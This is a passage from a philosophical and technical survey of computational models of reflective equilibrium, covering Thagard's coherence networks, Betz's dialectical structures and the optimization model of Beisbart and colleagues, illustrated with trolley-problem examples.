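At first both verdicts gain from their priority. "Don't push" gains slightly more, which lowers "Most lives" and raises "No killing". By the eighth cycle, these two principles lower "Switch" more than its priority raises it. The network ends at the best division.

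If Most lives starts at 0.5, as it might for a reasoner who already leans towards the principle, and nothing else changes, the network settles on Most lives and Switch, which scores 16. The verdict on all four statements reverses. Two people who agree about every link and weight can therefore disagree about all four statements because one of them began with more confidence in one principle.

In general, such a network may not settle at all. John Hopfield proved in 1982 that a network with symmetric links settles if its units update one at a time, though perhaps only at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. Thagard and Verbeurgt update all units together, so the proof does not apply to their networks, but they found few problems in practice. Their networks for judging explanations all settled in fewer than 200 cycles, and larger networks needed no more cycles than small ones.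 On their existing examples, the network, the greedy algorithm and semidefinite programming gave the same answers except when there were ties.

### ECHO and the priority of data

The general definition grew out of a program called ECHO, which Thagard introduced in *Explanatory coherence* (1989) to model how scientists choose between theories. ECHO builds its network according to seven principles:

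- **Symmetry:** if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
- **Explanation:** a hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with the other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- **Analogy:** similar hypotheses cohere if they explain similar evidence.
- **Data priority:** reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
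- **Contradiction:** contradictory propositions conflict.
- **Acceptability:** whether a proposition is acceptable depends on how well it coheres with the others.
- **System coherence:** the coherence of the whole system depends on the links between pairs.

Thagard later added that hypotheses can also conflict by competing to explain the same evidence.

A theory that explains more evidence gets more positive links, and one that needs fewer assumptions gets stronger links, so ECHO, unlike AGM, favors broad and simple theories. It gives priority to data in the same way as the special element in the trolley example. A unit held at full activation sends activation to the observations, but an observation that fits nothing else can still be rejected. Thagard ran the program on Lavoisier's case for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory of burning, and on Darwin's case for evolution against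 creationism. In both cases, ECHO favored the theory that scientists came to accept. By 1997, researchers had applied it to more than a dozen scientific and legal cases, some with over 150 propositions.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a person decides which propositions explain which and enters those links by hand. Someone who knows which theory won may unintentionally choose links that favor it. ECHO does show that its principles can reproduce a verdict on a large and complicated argument, which simpler rules may fail to do. Clark Glymour suggested replacing ECHO's calculation with a few simple equations, and Thagard replied that using them would lead to accepting some propositions of Ptolemy's astronomy over those of Copernicus.

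It is unclear what should count as data in ethics. Considered judgments are the obvious candidates, but observations have priority because the world helps to cause them, and philosophers dispute whether anything similar is true of moral judgments. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that it is not obvious how coherence could justify a judgment like "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people". They hope that moral views can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs they are linked to.

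### Capital punishment and four kinds of coherence

Thagard's *Ethical coherence* (1999) proposes combining four kinds of coherence in a single network. Its worked example is whether Canada should have executed Paul Bernardo, who was convicted in 1995 of murdering two teenage girls.

- **Deductive coherence** links principles to the judgments they imply. "Capital punishment is wrong" supports "Paul Bernardo should not be executed".
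- **Explanatory coherence** links factual hypotheses to evidence. Whether executions deter murder is a question of this kind.
- **Deliberative coherence** links actions to goals. If executions do deter murder, executing murderers serves the goal of preventing serious crime.
- **Analogical coherence** links similar cases. An opponent of the death penalty might compare an execution to other killings of a defenseless person.

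Deliberative coherence comes from Thagard and Millgram's *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), which treats a decision as the choice of the most coherent set of actions and goals. In ethics, deliberative coherence adds utilitarian considerations to the network alongside the principles that deductive coherence brings in, and neither automatically overrides the other.

A small version of the case shows how facts and values interact. Suppose the evidence supports deterrence with weight 1, and deterrence supports executing Bernardo with weight 4. The principle that capital punishment is wrong conflicts with executing him with weight 3. Because the principle is a firm conviction, it also has a priority of 2. The best division accepts the principle and rejects both deterrence and the execution, scoring 9 out of 10. If the evidence instead supported deterrence with weight 3, the best division would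 accept deterrence and the execution and reject the principle, scoring 10 out of 12.

In the version with weak evidence, the reasoner rejects the claim that executions deter murder, even though the only evidence about it is favorable, because rejecting it makes the moral conviction easier to hold. This can happen because the links are symmetric, which lets values influence factual beliefs as well as the reverse. Someone who accepts deterrence but still thinks executions are wrong scores only 6 in this version, though that view is not irrational. Daniels's requirement that background theories have independent support seems meant to prevent this sort of influence, and W has no equivalent. People show the same tendency in experiments on coherence shifts, which makes the network more plausible as psychology but less plausible as a guide to good reasoning.

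Setting the weights is another difficulty. In the history of science, a modeler can adjust them until the network gives the answer that scientists now accept, then keep those settings for new cases. Capital punishment has no agreed answer to calibrate against, so if a modeler adjusts the weights until the verdict looks right, the verdict reflects the modeler's own judgment.

### Millgram's objection

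Millgram later criticized Thagard's theory in "Coherence: The Price of the Ticket" (2000). Philosophers had long appealed to coherence without defining it, and Thagard had given them a definition exact enough to assess. Millgram argued that this definition could not serve their philosophical purposes, because nothing guarantees that the most coherent theory available is true.

The hardness result makes this problem worse. Even if the most coherent view deserved belief, people could usually find only an approximation to it, and a division can score close to the maximum while accepting quite different statements. In the trolley example, the runner-up has 94% of the best score, above the 87.8% that semidefinite programming guarantees, yet it disagrees with the best division about all four statements. A moral view with nearly maximal coherence may therefore be the opposite of the right one, whereas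 a delivery route 6% longer than the shortest is almost as good.

Thagard replied in "Coherence: The Price Is Right" (2012) that his account meets the philosophical, computational and psychological requirements for building theories of knowledge and ethics. He thinks explanatory coherence leads towards truth when a theory keeps explaining more phenomena and uncovers the mechanisms behind them, but that coherence alone does not. For the computational requirement, he can cite the tests in which different algorithms agreed.

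The reply is fairly persuasive for science, where one theory often explains much more than its rivals and a good approximation is likely to find it. It is less persuasive for moral dilemmas, where the considerations on each side can be almost equally strong, so an approximation may give the wrong answer.

Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, find a related confusion in the psychological claim. Thagard and Verbeurgt's model assumes that people draw reasonable conclusions by computing the most coherent division. If that computation is infeasible and people use a shortcut that often gives a different result, the shortcut doesn't explain how people maximize coherence, because those who use it often fail to do so.

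### Networks presented as reflective equilibrium

Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker (2017), in *Computational models of ethical decision-making*, were among the first to present a network of this kind explicitly as a model of reflective equilibrium. The model was meant for machines that work alongside people in uncertain situations where ethical problems may arise. Like Thagard, they proposed combining several kinds of coherence in a single constraint satisfaction problem. The machine would assess several ethical principles at once and resolve conflicts between them according to the context, so it would not need a fixed ranking. They also reviewed earlier methods in machine ethics and developed a small programming language for writing such models.

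*Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) builds on this work with a full example in which a doctor follows the recommendation of an AI diagnostic system and the patient receives the wrong treatment. The network contains 30 claims about who is responsible, along with supporting facts, moral considerations and analogies, such as a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Every link has weight 1. Claims that investigators can test start with an activation of 2P − 1, where P is a probability obtained from testing. Other claims start at the average opinion in a survey, on a scale from −1 to 1.

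Ge and Zhu run three scenarios with the same links and different starting values:

| Change in starting values | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of a design error (P = 0.9, so the claim starts at 0.8) | The developer and the doctor |
| The doctor's malpractice starts at 0.6 | The doctor alone |
| Two claims in favor of collective responsibility start at 0.8 | No individual |

Each outcome seems sensible given its scenario. The starting values determine where the network stops, but W depends only on the links, which are the same in every scenario. Ge and Zhu define the equilibrium they seek as the division with the greatest W, so either the three outcomes tie or at least one is not an equilibrium by that definition.

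Ge and Zhu's network also treats evidence oddly. In ECHO, an observation has a permanent link to a source of activation. In Ge and Zhu's network, discovering a design error only gives a claim a high starting value, which decays by 5% per cycle unless other claims sustain it. A popular opinion enters the same way and can have as much influence as a test result.

Ge and Zhu acknowledge the objection that reflective equilibrium is arbitrary if it depends on initial beliefs. They see this dependence as an advantage here, since standards of responsibility should adapt as technology and public attitudes change. That may be reasonable for a policy that society expects to revise, but it is harder to defend in a method for justifying moral views, because a survey with a slightly different sample could change who is to blame.

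### Theories and commitments as equals

Beisbart and colleagues object that Thagard's model and the 2017 model characterize coherence but do not distinguish theories from commitments. In these models, principles and judgments are elements of one network, joined by symmetric links. In reflective equilibrium their roles differ, since a theory is supposed to account for the commitments and not vice versa.

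Most lives implies Switch but not the reverse, so someone can consistently accept the verdict and reject the principle. Because of the symmetry, doing so loses 4 points in the example. Rejecting both earns 4 points, as many as accepting both, even though rejecting a principle along with one of its implications supports nothing the reasoner still believes. The winning division gets part of its score this way.

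W also does not measure how far a reasoner has moved from their initial commitments. Giving some judgments priority comes close to doing this, but it protects only the judgments that the modeler picks. Beisbart and his co-authors propose an optimization model that scores closeness to the initial commitments separately from the fit between the theory and the current commitments.

Thagard and Verbeurgt mention another limit in an endnote: constraints between pairs cannot represent a conflict among three or more statements when any two of them are compatible. The footbridge conflict has this form once it includes the premise that nobody can save all six people. Putting a negative constraint of weight 1 between each pair does not help, because rejecting one of the three statements and rejecting two both score 2, although rejecting one is enough to restore consistency. The trolley network above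 avoids the problem by leaving out the factual premise. Thagard's network for the Bernardo case likewise leaves out the premise that executing Bernardo would be an instance of capital punishment. A reasoner who uses such a network cannot respond to a conflict by questioning the omitted premise.

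## Dialectical structures, or debates as networks of arguments

Because an argument can have several premises, it can represent the three-way conflict in the footbridge case, which links between pairs of statements cannot. The philosopher Gregor Betz made arguments the basic unit of his theory of dialectical structures, which he developed in several papers and a 2010 book. Beisbart, Betz and Brun later built their optimization model of reflective equilibrium on this theory.

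### Sentences and arguments

A dialectical structure consists of a pool of sentences and a list of arguments. The pool is closed under negation, so it contains the negation of every sentence in it. An argument is a set of premises and one conclusion, all from the pool. The wording of the sentences does not matter, so a program can replace them with numbers. In theodias, a software package for the theory, the list 1, 3, −4 stands for an argument from sentences 1 and 3 to the negation of sentence 4.

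This example uses Most lives, Switch and Don't push from the trolley network and adds the premise missing from it, **Forced choice**: on the footbridge, nobody can save both the man and the five. These four sentences and their negations make a pool of eight sentences.

Two arguments connect these sentences. The footbridge argument has the premises Don't push and Forced choice, and its conclusion is that Most lives is false. The switch argument has the premise Most lives and the conclusion Switch.

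One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion is the negation of one of those premises. The footbridge argument attacks the switch argument because it gives people a reason to reject the premise Most lives, but the step from Most lives to Switch remains valid. An argument map is a diagram of these relations.

### Positions and consistency

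A position is the set of sentences that someone accepts. It is complete if the person accepts or rejects every sentence and partial if they leave some open. A position is minimally consistent if it does not contain both a sentence and its negation. With four sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁴ = 81 minimally consistent positions, and 16 of them are complete.

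A complete position is fully consistent if it is minimally consistent and accepts the conclusion of every argument whose premises it accepts.

| Row | Most lives | Switch | Don't push | Forced choice | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | No (footbridge argument) |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | Yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | Yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | Yes |
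| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | No (both arguments) |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | No (switch argument) |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | No (switch argument) |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | No (switch argument) |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | no | Yes |
| 11 | no | yes | no | yes | Yes |
| 12 | no | yes | no | no | Yes |
| 13 | no | no | yes | yes | Yes |
| 14 | no | no | yes | no | Yes |
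| 15 | no | no | no | yes | Yes |
| 16 | no | no | no | no | Yes |

Eleven complete positions are consistent. A partial position is consistent if at least one of these eleven extends it, meaning that the complete position contains everything in the partial one. Someone who accepts Most lives, Don't push and Forced choice, and has no view on Switch, holds a minimally consistent position. But only rows 1 and 5 extend it, and both are inconsistent, so it is inconsistent too. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a reasoner's commitments may contain a hidden conflict like this, but a theory has to be fully consistent.

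The closure of a consistent position contains everything that the position implies, given the arguments. It consists of what all the consistent complete positions that extend the position have in common. Rows 2, 3 and 4 extend Most lives. All three accept Switch but differ on the rest, so the closure of Most lives contains only Most lives and Switch. If the reasoner also accepts Forced choice, only row 3 remains, and the closure includes the rejection of Don't push. This follows from the footbridge argument, because anyone who denies its conclusion but accepts one of its premises must reject the other.

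Two positions are compatible if some consistent complete position extends both. Two consistent positions can be incompatible, as an example from Freivogel shows. It contains three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not push a man into its path. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third verdicts and the negation of the second. The three verdicts are consistent with one another, and the principle is consistent on its own, but no consistent complete position contains all four.

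### Degrees of justification

One position can favor another without implying it. Betz (2011), in *On degrees of justification*, measures this by counting. Let σ(B) be the number of consistent complete positions that extend B, and σ(A, B) the number that extend both A and B. The degree of justification of A given B is

DOJ(A | B) = σ(A, B) / σ(B)

The ratio is undefined if B is inconsistent, since σ(B) is then zero. The degree of justification of A on its own is its share of all consistent complete positions. The table above gives these values:

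| Position | Given | Rows | Degree of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | nothing | 3 of 11 | 0.27 |
| Most lives | Switch | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Switch | Most lives | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Most lives | Don't push | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Most lives | Forced choice | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Most lives | Don't push, Forced choice | 0 of 2 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that B implies A, and 0 means that they are incompatible. Unlike the links in Thagard's networks, the measure is directional. For example, the principle implies the verdict about the switch, but the verdict only makes the principle more likely. The measure also captures the three-way conflict, since Don't push and Forced choice are each compatible with Most lives but together rule it out.

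Betz proved that these ratios are conditional probabilities. *Degrees of justification*, a documentation page for another software package, taupy, explains them in terms of a random draw. If one of the eleven consistent rows is drawn at random, each with the same chance, the chance that it accepts Most lives is 3/11. The probability given Switch is found by discarding the four rows that reject Switch and drawing from the other seven. The usual rules of probability follow. For example, the chance of drawing a row that accepts both sentences is 7/11 × 3/7 = 3/11.

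The rules apply to positions, but not automatically to compound sentences. If a modeler adds "Most lives or Switch" to the pool as a fifth sentence, the program will count positions that accept Most lives but reject the new sentence, until the modeler also adds an argument from Most lives to the new sentence.

Counting positions requires no initial probabilities, but it penalizes principles for having consequences. In Freivogel's example, nine of the 16 complete positions are consistent and only one of them accepts the principle, so the principle's degree of justification is 1/9. If it also implied two further, unrelated verdicts, the figure would fall to 1/33, even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. Betz argues for believing sentences with a high degree of justification because doing so makes a person's overall position more robust. This is a reason for caution that favors unambitious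 claims over the broad principles that reflective equilibrium is meant to reward.

### What a new argument changes

Suppose someone points out that switching and pushing both kill one person to save five. They conclude that if the bystander should switch, and nobody on the footbridge can save all six, then pushing the man is not wrong. This parity argument has the premises Switch and Forced choice, and its conclusion is the negation of Don't push. It rules out row 9, leaving ten consistent positions.

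The degree of justification of *Don't push* falls from 5/11 to 4/10. That of *Most lives* rises from 3/11 to 3/10, because the parity argument attacks a premise of the argument against it. As Betz intended, attacking a sentence lowers its degree of justification, while supporting or defending it raises it.

A new argument can remove consistent positions but never add any. It rules out the positions that accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. An argument with one premise therefore rules out a quarter of all complete positions, and one with two premises rules out an eighth, though earlier arguments may already have excluded some of these. If the switch and parity arguments had come first, the footbridge argument would have removed nothing, because those two already require anyone who accepts Most lives to accept Switch, and to reject Don't push if they also accept Forced choice.

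Inferential density measures how far the arguments have narrowed the choice. For n sentences, not counting negations, and σ consistent complete positions, it is

D = (n − log₂ σ) / n

Without arguments, σ is 2ⁿ and the density is 0. The density is 1 when only one position is left. In the trolley example, it is 0.14 with two arguments and 0.17 with three. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, interprets n(1 − D) as the average number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make freely before the arguments determine the rest. With 20 sentences and a density of 0.4, a person can make 12 such decisions on average. This moderate density leaves only 4,096 of the 1,048,576 complete positions.

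Kopecky requires that the arguments always leave at least one consistent position. If they left none, they could not all be valid. When a new argument rules out a person's position in a simulated debate, that person has to move to one that is still consistent.

### When there are too many positions to count

Counting the consistent complete positions is a problem known as #SAT, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The standard version of theodias is fast for pools of fewer than 15 sentences. Another version works better with larger pools, but calculating all the consistent positions still becomes difficult.

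The problem is worse for mutual coherence, a measure of how well two people's positions support each other. Betz, Chekan and Mchedlidze (2023), in *Heuristic Algorithms for the Approximation of Mutual Coherence*, suggest using it in tools like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to a questionnaire. The Wahl-O-Mat ignores logical relations between the answers. Mutual coherence includes them by comparing each part X of one position with the whole of the other position, B:

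Conf(X, B) = [DOJ(B | X) − DOJ(B | ¬X)] / [DOJ(B | X) + DOJ(B | ¬X)]

Here ¬X covers every consistent complete position that does not extend X. The value is set to 1 if B implies X and to −1 if B excludes X. The program averages these values over all the parts, does the same with the two positions swapped, and takes the mean of the two averages. For example, if one person accepts only "Most lives" and another accepts only "Switch", the values with the original two arguments are 1/3 and 1, so the mutual coherence of their positions is 2/3.

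A position on ten sentences has 1,023 parts, and scoring each one may take several counts. Betz and colleagues found that some parts can be scored without counting. Any part containing a sentence that the other person denies scores −1, and any part that the other person fully accepts scores 1. One direct disagreement determines the scores of about half the parts, and three determine the scores of about seven eighths. The program then estimates the average score of the remaining parts from a small random sample.

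Betz and colleagues tested this on 1,627 pairs of positions from 63 artificial argument maps. When the sample had half as many parts as the position had sentences, the mean squared error was 0.0035, or a typical error of about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. With three times as many parts as sentences, it fell to 0.0007. The shortcut reduces the number of counts but doesn't make individual counts easier. Because the tests required exact answers for comparison, they could cover only positions on five sentences in the largest maps, which had 200 statements.

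### Deductive, fixed and shared arguments

The theory treats every argument as deductive, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion. Everyday arguments are rarely this strict, but Betz (2008), in *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, assumes that an analyst can reconstruct them as valid, often by writing out an unstated premise. Kopecky discusses someone who sees some yellow ducks on a pond and concludes that all the ducks there are yellow. The argument becomes valid with the added premise that the other ducks are like the ones observed, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can reject that premise.

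The parity argument shows why this step matters. It rules out row 9, which accepts Switch, Don't push and Forced choice and rejects Most lives. Many people hold this view of the trolley cases. They would reply that pushing a man differs morally from switching a trolley, so the argument needs the further premise that there is no such difference. If the modeler adds this premise to the pool, people can reject it and keep their other views. If the modeler leaves it out, the program treats their view as a contradiction.

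The modeler also has to supply all the arguments in advance. Row 4 combines Most lives with the claims that the choice is not forced and that pushing the man is not wrong. This makes no sense, because someone who can save all six and must save as many as possible must not kill the man. But none of the three arguments excludes this combination. Adding an argument that excludes it lowers the degree of justification of Most lives from 3/10 to 2/9. A missing argument can therefore make a principle look better supported than it is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the list could include arguments that are valid only given certain background theories, which would bring their model closer to wide equilibrium.

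Finally, everyone accepts every argument on the list as valid, so people can disagree about premises and conclusions but not about whether a conclusion follows. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, drop this assumption. In their framework, a separate sentence can state that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Someone can accept the premises and still reject the argument if they accept information incompatible with that sentence. People can also reject an argument because they doubt a premise, even if they have no counterargument.

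Betz's theory can also represent doubt, since a partial position can leave a premise open. But Kopecky points out that such positions cannot distinguish someone who has considered a sentence and remains undecided from someone who has never thought about it.

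## Reflective equilibrium as an optimization problem

Degrees of justification are higher for cautious claims than for broad principles. Beisbart and colleagues keep Betz's sentences and arguments but replace degrees of justification with a score that is higher for short theories with many consequences. In their model, reflective equilibrium is a search for the highest-scoring combination of theory and commitments.

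### The three scores

A state of the model is a pair (C, T), where C is the reasoner's current set of commitments and T is their theory. C may contain an implicit contradiction, but T must be consistent. Any sentence in the pool can serve as a principle, even a verdict on a single case. The theory's content, T̄, is the closure of T, and C₀ is the set of initial commitments.

Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments, and faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones. Both use a weighted Hamming distance, which goes through the pool sentence by sentence and adds a penalty wherever two sets differ:

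| For a given sentence | Account (C compared with T̄) | Faithfulness (C₀ compared with C) |
|---|---|---|
| The sets agree, or neither takes a view | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second set takes a view | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first set takes a view | 1 | 1 |
| The sets contradict each other | 1 | 1 |

Call the two totals D_acc and D_faith, and let N be the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. With G(x) = 1 − x², the scores are:

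- **Account:** A(C, T) = G(D_acc / N)
- **Faithfulness:** F(C | C₀) = G(D_faith / N)
- **Systematicity:** S(T) = G((|T| − 1) / |T̄|), where |T| is the number of principles and |T̄| the number of sentences in the theory's content. An empty theory scores 0.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = wA · A(C, T) + wS · S(T) + wF · F(C | C₀)

The penalty of 0.3 gives the reasoner a mild incentive to accept whatever their theory implies, and faithfulness does not penalize them for these additions. A commitment that the theory contradicts receives the same penalty as one it doesn't cover. This equal treatment is debatable, and Freivogel, discussing a simpler measure of account, suggests that contradictions should arguably count for more.

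Because G squares the distance, each additional misfit lowers account by more than the one before. In a pool of ten sentences, the first commitment that the theory fails to imply lowers account by 0.01, and the fifth lowers it by 0.09.

### The rules of revision

The reasoner starts with C₀ and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two steps:

1. **Revise the theory.** Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
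2. **Revise the commitments.** Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.

When several options tie for best, the reasoner keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The process stops when a full round changes nothing.

### A worked trolley case

Freivogel applies the rules to the last section's example of incompatible positions. Its verdicts are *Don't frame* for the judge, *Switch* for the bystander at the switch and *Don't push* for the bystander on the footbridge. Its principle, *No killing*, is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This implies *Don't frame*, *Don't push* and the negation of *Switch*. The reasoner begins with the three verdicts and no view on *No killing*. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

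Faithfulness is 1 in the first step, since the commitments haven't changed. If the theory is *No killing* alone, it contradicts *Switch* (penalty 1) and contains one sentence the reasoner has not accepted, *No killing* itself (penalty 0.3). The distance is 1.3, so account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. If the theory lists the three verdicts instead, the only penalty is 0.3, because *Switch* implies that *No killing* is false and the reasoner has not accepted this. Account rises to 0.994, but this theory has three principles for a content of four sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

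| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Don't frame, Switch, Don't push | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Don't frame, Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Don't frame | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 |

The reasoner adopts *No killing* and then revises the commitments to suit it:

| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three verdicts | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
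| The three verdicts and No killing | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| No killing, Don't frame, Don't push | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| No killing, Don't frame, Don't push, not Switch | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The last row is the best option. The theory then implies every commitment and nothing else, so another round would change nothing. The reasoner now accepts the unwelcome conclusion that the bystander must let the five people on the track die.

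### How the weights decide the verdict

Someone who would rather keep all three verdicts could accept them as both theory and commitments and also reject *No killing*, which *Switch* rules out. Account is perfect in this state, as it is in Freivogel's end state, so the comparison depends on the other two scores:

- Giving up *Switch*: Z = wA + wS + (15/16)wF
- Keeping all three verdicts: Z = wA + (3/4)wS + wF

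The first state loses a sixteenth of the faithfulness weight (wF) because it contradicts one of the initial commitments. The second, which keeps the verdicts, loses a quarter of the systematicity weight (wS) because it needs three principles. The second state therefore scores higher exactly when wF/16 > wS/4, that is, when wF is more than four times wS.

There is also a third candidate, which is to adopt *No killing* as the theory, accept it as a commitment, and hold on to *Switch* anyway. Three settings of the weights produce three different winners:

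| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Give up Switch | Keep the verdicts, reject No killing | Keep Switch and accept No killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | **0.994** | 0.913 | 0.966 |
| 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.975 | **0.988** | 0.966 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.900 | **0.988** |

In each row, the winner has the highest score of all possible states, and the process reaches it from the three verdicts. But the winner in the last row includes both a principle and a verdict that contradicts it. It still scores highest because account has so little weight in that row that a contradiction barely lowers the score.

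For this reason, Beisbart and colleagues don't define equilibrium by the score alone. They distinguish four kinds of state:

- A **fixed point** is a state where the process stops.
- A **global optimum** is a state that no other state beats on Z, given the same initial commitments.
- An **equilibrium state** is a global optimum whose theory and commitments are consistent with each other.
- A **full equilibrium state** is a global optimum whose theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

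The winners in the first two rows are full equilibrium states. The winner in the last row is a fixed point and a global optimum, but not an equilibrium state.

### Why the process always stops

Whenever the reasoner revises the theory or the commitments, keeping the current version is an option, so the version they choose can't lower Z.

A pool of N sentences allows 3ᴺ sets of commitments and at most 3ᴺ theories, so the number of states is finite. The reasoner keeps the current option in a tie, so every change they make raises Z, and they can never return to a state they have left. Because there are only finitely many states, the process must stop at a fixed point.

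The householder in the lying example could alternate forever between a ban and a judgment because AGM always accepts the newest sentence. Here a single score governs every step, which prevents such a cycle. The proof assumes that the score stays fixed. It no longer applies if the reasoner changes the weights midway or learns a new argument, because a state they had left might then score best.

Beisbart and colleagues prove three further results:

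- **Some process can reach every full equilibrium state.** The proof uses the commitments of the equilibrium itself as the initial commitments. From there the theory is already among the best available, and no change to the commitments can improve the score. This doesn't show that anyone could get there from different views.
- **Every fixed point is a global optimum if account has a weight of 0 or 1.** With a weight of 0, nothing connects theory and commitments, so the reasoner can optimize each separately. With a weight of 1, only fit matters, and the reasoner can make it perfect by accepting everything their first theory implies. Both settings defeat the purpose of the method.
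- **Results for several weightings carry over to the weightings between them.** If several settings of the weights give the same global optima, so does every weighted average of those settings. This holds because Z is a weighted sum, and it lets researchers test the corners of a region of weights and draw conclusions about the interior. The same is true of the path of the process, as long as it involves no random choices.

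None of these results guarantees that a fixed point is a global optimum at ordinary weights. Each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, so the reasoner can get stuck in a state that they could improve only by changing both at once. The greedy algorithm for constraint satisfaction has the same weakness.

### The original tests

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on an abstract pool of seven sentences. In this pool, s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆, and s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. The two potential principles, s₁ and s₂, therefore contradict each other. The weights were 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

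| Case | Initial commitments | Theory at the end | Initial commitments lost | Final Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₁ | None | 1 |
| B | s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₁ | s₂ | 0.998 |
| C | s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | s₁ or s₂ | s₆ and s₇, or s₃ and s₄ | 0.992 |
| D | s₃, s₄, s₅, not s₆, s₇ | s₁ | s₇ | 0.998 |

All four cases end in full equilibrium states. In case B the initial commitments contradict each other, since s₂ implies that s₄ is false, and the process resolves this by rejecting s₂. The loss of s₇ in case D is harder to defend, because s₇ is compatible with everything else the reasoner believes. They drop it only because their theory doesn't imply it and, at these weights, a gap in account outweighs a lost commitment.

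Case C is symmetrical, so s₁ and s₂ are equally good. This is one run of the process:

| Step | Change | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt the theory {s₂, s₃} | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accept everything the theory implies, and so deny s₄ | 0.987 |
| 3 | Reduce the theory to {s₂} | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drop s₃ from the commitments | 0.992 |

The reasoner could have chosen {s₂} in step 1, but s₃ contributed more to Z then because the penalties are squared. In either step, leaving s₃ out of the theory adds 0.011 to Z through systematicity. In step 1 the fit was already poor, so leaving it out would have subtracted 0.030 through account. By step 3 the fit was perfect, and leaving it out subtracted only 0.007.

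In step 1 the theories {s₁, s₇} and {s₂, s₃} score equally well, and a random choice between them determines where the reasoner ends up. The two end points agree on s₅ and contradict each other on s₁, s₂, s₄ and s₆. Only one includes a commitment about s₃, and only the other includes one about s₇. Intrapersonal convergence therefore fails in an example with only seven sentences. The initial commitments were consistent and implied that s₁ and s₂ were both false, but the reasoner ends up accepting one of them because the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of two earlier commitments.

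Beisbart and colleagues also ran two sets of 500 simulations on the same seven sentences. The first set used random initial commitments with the weights above, and the second used random weights with the initial commitments of the four cases.

| | Random initial commitments | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points that were global optima | 95% | 88% |
| Full equilibrium states among those optima | 75% | 65% |
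| Full equilibrium states among all runs | about 71% | about 57% |

These rates are high, but they all come from one small structure in which two sentences imply most of the others. *Summary*, a chapter of a later technical report that tests the model on many random structures, describes the share of full equilibrium states as rather low overall.

### What counts as a principle

The pool and the arguments stay fixed throughout, so the reasoner can't think of a new principle, and its verdicts depend on which principles the modeler included. In the trolley case, the reasoner gives up *Switch* because *No killing* is the only available principle that covers several verdicts. Suppose the modeler adds a fifth sentence, a principle that forbids intended killing but sometimes allows killing as a side effect, and that implies all three verdicts. With Freivogel's weights, the reasoner immediately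 adopts this principle, rejects *No killing* and keeps every verdict, including *Switch*, which gives a perfect score of 1.

The fifth sentence could also have been "Don't frame, Switch and Don't push are all correct". This is a list of verdicts joined by "and", but it implies the same sentences, so it also leads to a score of 1. Sentences in the model have no internal structure, so the program can't distinguish a real principle from a list. Beisbart and colleagues recommend leaving complicated principles out of the pool. That solves the problem in practice, but the modeler has to judge which principles are simple before the program runs.

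The formula for systematicity has a related flaw. A theory with one principle scores 1 − (0/|T̄|)² = 1, however much or little it implies. *Don't push* on its own therefore scores the same as *No killing*, which settles all four questions. Scope affects this score only if the theory has at least two principles; otherwise it matters only indirectly, through account.

This can lead the process to a very thin theory. Suppose the trolley reasoner begins with the three verdicts and also explicitly rejects *No killing*. The rejection has no new logical content, because *Switch* already implies it. With Freivogel's weights, the process now runs as follows:

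1. The reasoner adopts a theory made up of *Switch* and one of the other two verdicts, chosen at random (Z = 0.927).
2. They drop the verdict that this theory leaves out (0.955).
3. They reduce the theory to *Switch* alone (0.959).
4. They drop the other remaining verdict (0.975).

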